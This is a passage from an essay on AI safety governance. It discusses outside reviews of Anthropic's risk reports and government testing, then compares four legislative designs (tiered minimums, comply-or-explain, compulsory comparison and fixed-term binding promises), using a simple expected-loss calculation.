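Anthropic could have vetoed one of METR's reviews in 2026. Reviewers have more freedom under the formal process in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). They must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic gives them a Risk Report, redacted only as needed to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are fair. They must not reveal confidential details but may otherwise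 criticise whatever they like.

Anthropic has to use this process when it heavily redacts a report on a model past the AI research threshold. In November it announced that it had met the threshold, but based this partly on models it had not yet built. The next heavily redacted report may therefore show how strictly the company interprets its own rule.

The government-run AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it can compare labs on the same scale, which a reviewer of a single company's report cannot do. But its published results on Mythos mostly cover what the model can do, and a lab could allow such tests while protecting its weights badly.

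From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large labs. Until then, a lab that pays for an audit does so voluntarily, like the British companies that kept their audits when they could have dropped them. After that, outsiders will have to compare labs by what their audits cover. A lab that lets auditors measure how long skilled attackers take to get past its filters is taking a bigger risk than one whose auditors only confirm that it followed its procedures.

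Checks like these also make a lab's intentions less important. If a competent tester finds that attackers need hundreds of hours to get past a model's filters, the public is equally well protected whether the lab built the filters out of conscience or to win a contract. Intentions matter mainly because they help people predict what they cannot observe. They will still matter to some extent, because test results soon go out of date and a lab makes many decisions between tests. The public would have to take less on trust if testers had continuous access instead of visiting once a year.

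### Four ways to write the law

Legislators can raise the minimum without making every lab look the same. Four designs would each leave outsiders something to learn.

| Design | What outsiders would learn | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum with published higher tiers | which labs do more than they have to, and how much more | all labs reach the top tier, or none leaves the bottom |
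| Comply or explain | which standard practices a lab rejects, and why | labs give stock explanations that nobody challenges |
| Compulsory public comparison | how labs' rules and test results differ | labs work on the score instead of on safety |
| Voluntary promises that bind for a fixed term | which labs are willing to bind themselves | labs promise nothing, or cannot drop a bad rule |

The tiered design would require every lab to meet minimum safety standards set by the state. SB 53 has no such standards, but California's recommendations of November 2026 include them. The law would also define higher tiers that labs could choose to join, and inspectors would confirm that they qualified. Outsiders could then compare labs' extra efforts on one scale, which they cannot do with acts as different as a delayed release and a lost contract.

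The spacing of the tiers matters most, for the reason Spence gave. If the second tier is easy to reach, every lab will reach it, and it will be as uninformative as an A grade on a Los Angeles restaurant. If it requires security against attacks by the most capable states, no lab will try. A tier that required published outside reviews might fall between these extremes, as in the example where only the careful lab invited reviewers.

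A comply-or-explain rule requires a company to follow a standard or say publicly why it does not. India's 2013 law on social spending originally worked this way, and part of Anthropic's policy does now. The company promises to maintain the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to report any change. Applied to safety frameworks, the rule would make labs give reasons for what they leave out, which SB 53 does not require. For example, a lab that did not give outside testers access to a version of its model without filters would have to explain why.

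The weakness is that any lab can write a plausible explanation. Non-profits such as the Midas Project would probably challenge poor explanations, but their complaints about OpenAI have not yet led to a public ruling. The design would work better if an official could reject an explanation.

Under compulsory comparison, the state would require labs to report in a common format and would publish the results side by side. SaferAI has already compared the wording of frameworks in this way. A state scorecard based on wording would soon reveal little, because every lab could copy the best phrases. Figures are harder to copy, particularly if outside testers produce them, but labs could still neglect whatever the scorecard left out, as American nursing homes did. Compulsory comparison may be the easiest design to adopt, because the state would not have to decide how much safety is enough.

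The last design addresses the main weakness of voluntary promises, which is that labs could rewrite them. A lab could still promise nothing beyond the minimum, but if it registered a promise for a set term, it could not withdraw or weaken it until the term ended. If Anthropic had registered its pause commitment for two years in 2025, it could not have dropped the commitment in February 2026.

How long a promise lasts affects which labs sign it. In the earlier example, the committed lab loses 4 by pausing, the indifferent lab loses 20, and either gains 3 from being believed. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any six months that a pause comes due, and neither lab can get out of it. The indifferent lab expects to lose 1 from a six-month promise, which is less than the 3 it gains, so it signs. Over two years, the chance of a pause rises to about 19%. The indifferent lab then expects to lose 3.7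 and stays out, while the committed lab expects to lose 0.7 and signs.

Binding labs to their promises for a long term has its own risks in a field that changes this quickly. A law that held Anthropic to its original sixfold safety margin, which nobody knew how to measure, would have wasted its researchers' time. The law could let an official release a lab from a promise that no longer made sense, after hearing objections in public. Cautious labs might still promise less than they do now, because their lawyers would warn them about getting stuck with a promise.

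A legislature could reduce that risk by combining this design with the tiers. A lab could join a higher tier for two years, and the state would write and update the rule. The lab would not have to guess which tests would still make sense in two years, but it could not leave early if the rule became burdensome.
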